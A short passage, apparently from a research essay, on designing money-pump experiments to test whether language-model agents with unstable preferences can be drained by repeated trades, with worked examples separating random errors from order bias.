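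There is a similar gap in the evidence on exploitable trades. Wang and colleagues mention exploitation as a risk of unstable preferences, but they offered choices between tasks, not trades that could drain a budget. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B gave inconsistent buying and selling prices, but they collected those prices in separate questions. Their results therefore don't show that the model would keep accepting losing trades if a dealer traded the same mug with it repeatedly.

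A money-pump experiment with agents would need a baseline for ordinary errors. Suppose a trader prefers a mug to a notebook but makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, and she ignores a 10-cent fee on each swap. Over many offers, she will hold the mug about 90% of the time, so she will swap it for the notebook by mistake on 9% of offers and swap back on another 9%. Every 100 offers will therefore cost her about $1.80, even though her ranking never changes.

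Now suppose she always takes whichever object the dealer mentions first. The dealer can make her swap every time by first mentioning the object she doesn't have, and 100 offers will cost her $10. She has no cycle of preferences, because a cycle needs at least three objects. A large loss would therefore be evidence of cyclic preferences only if it persisted when the experimenter randomized the order of the options.
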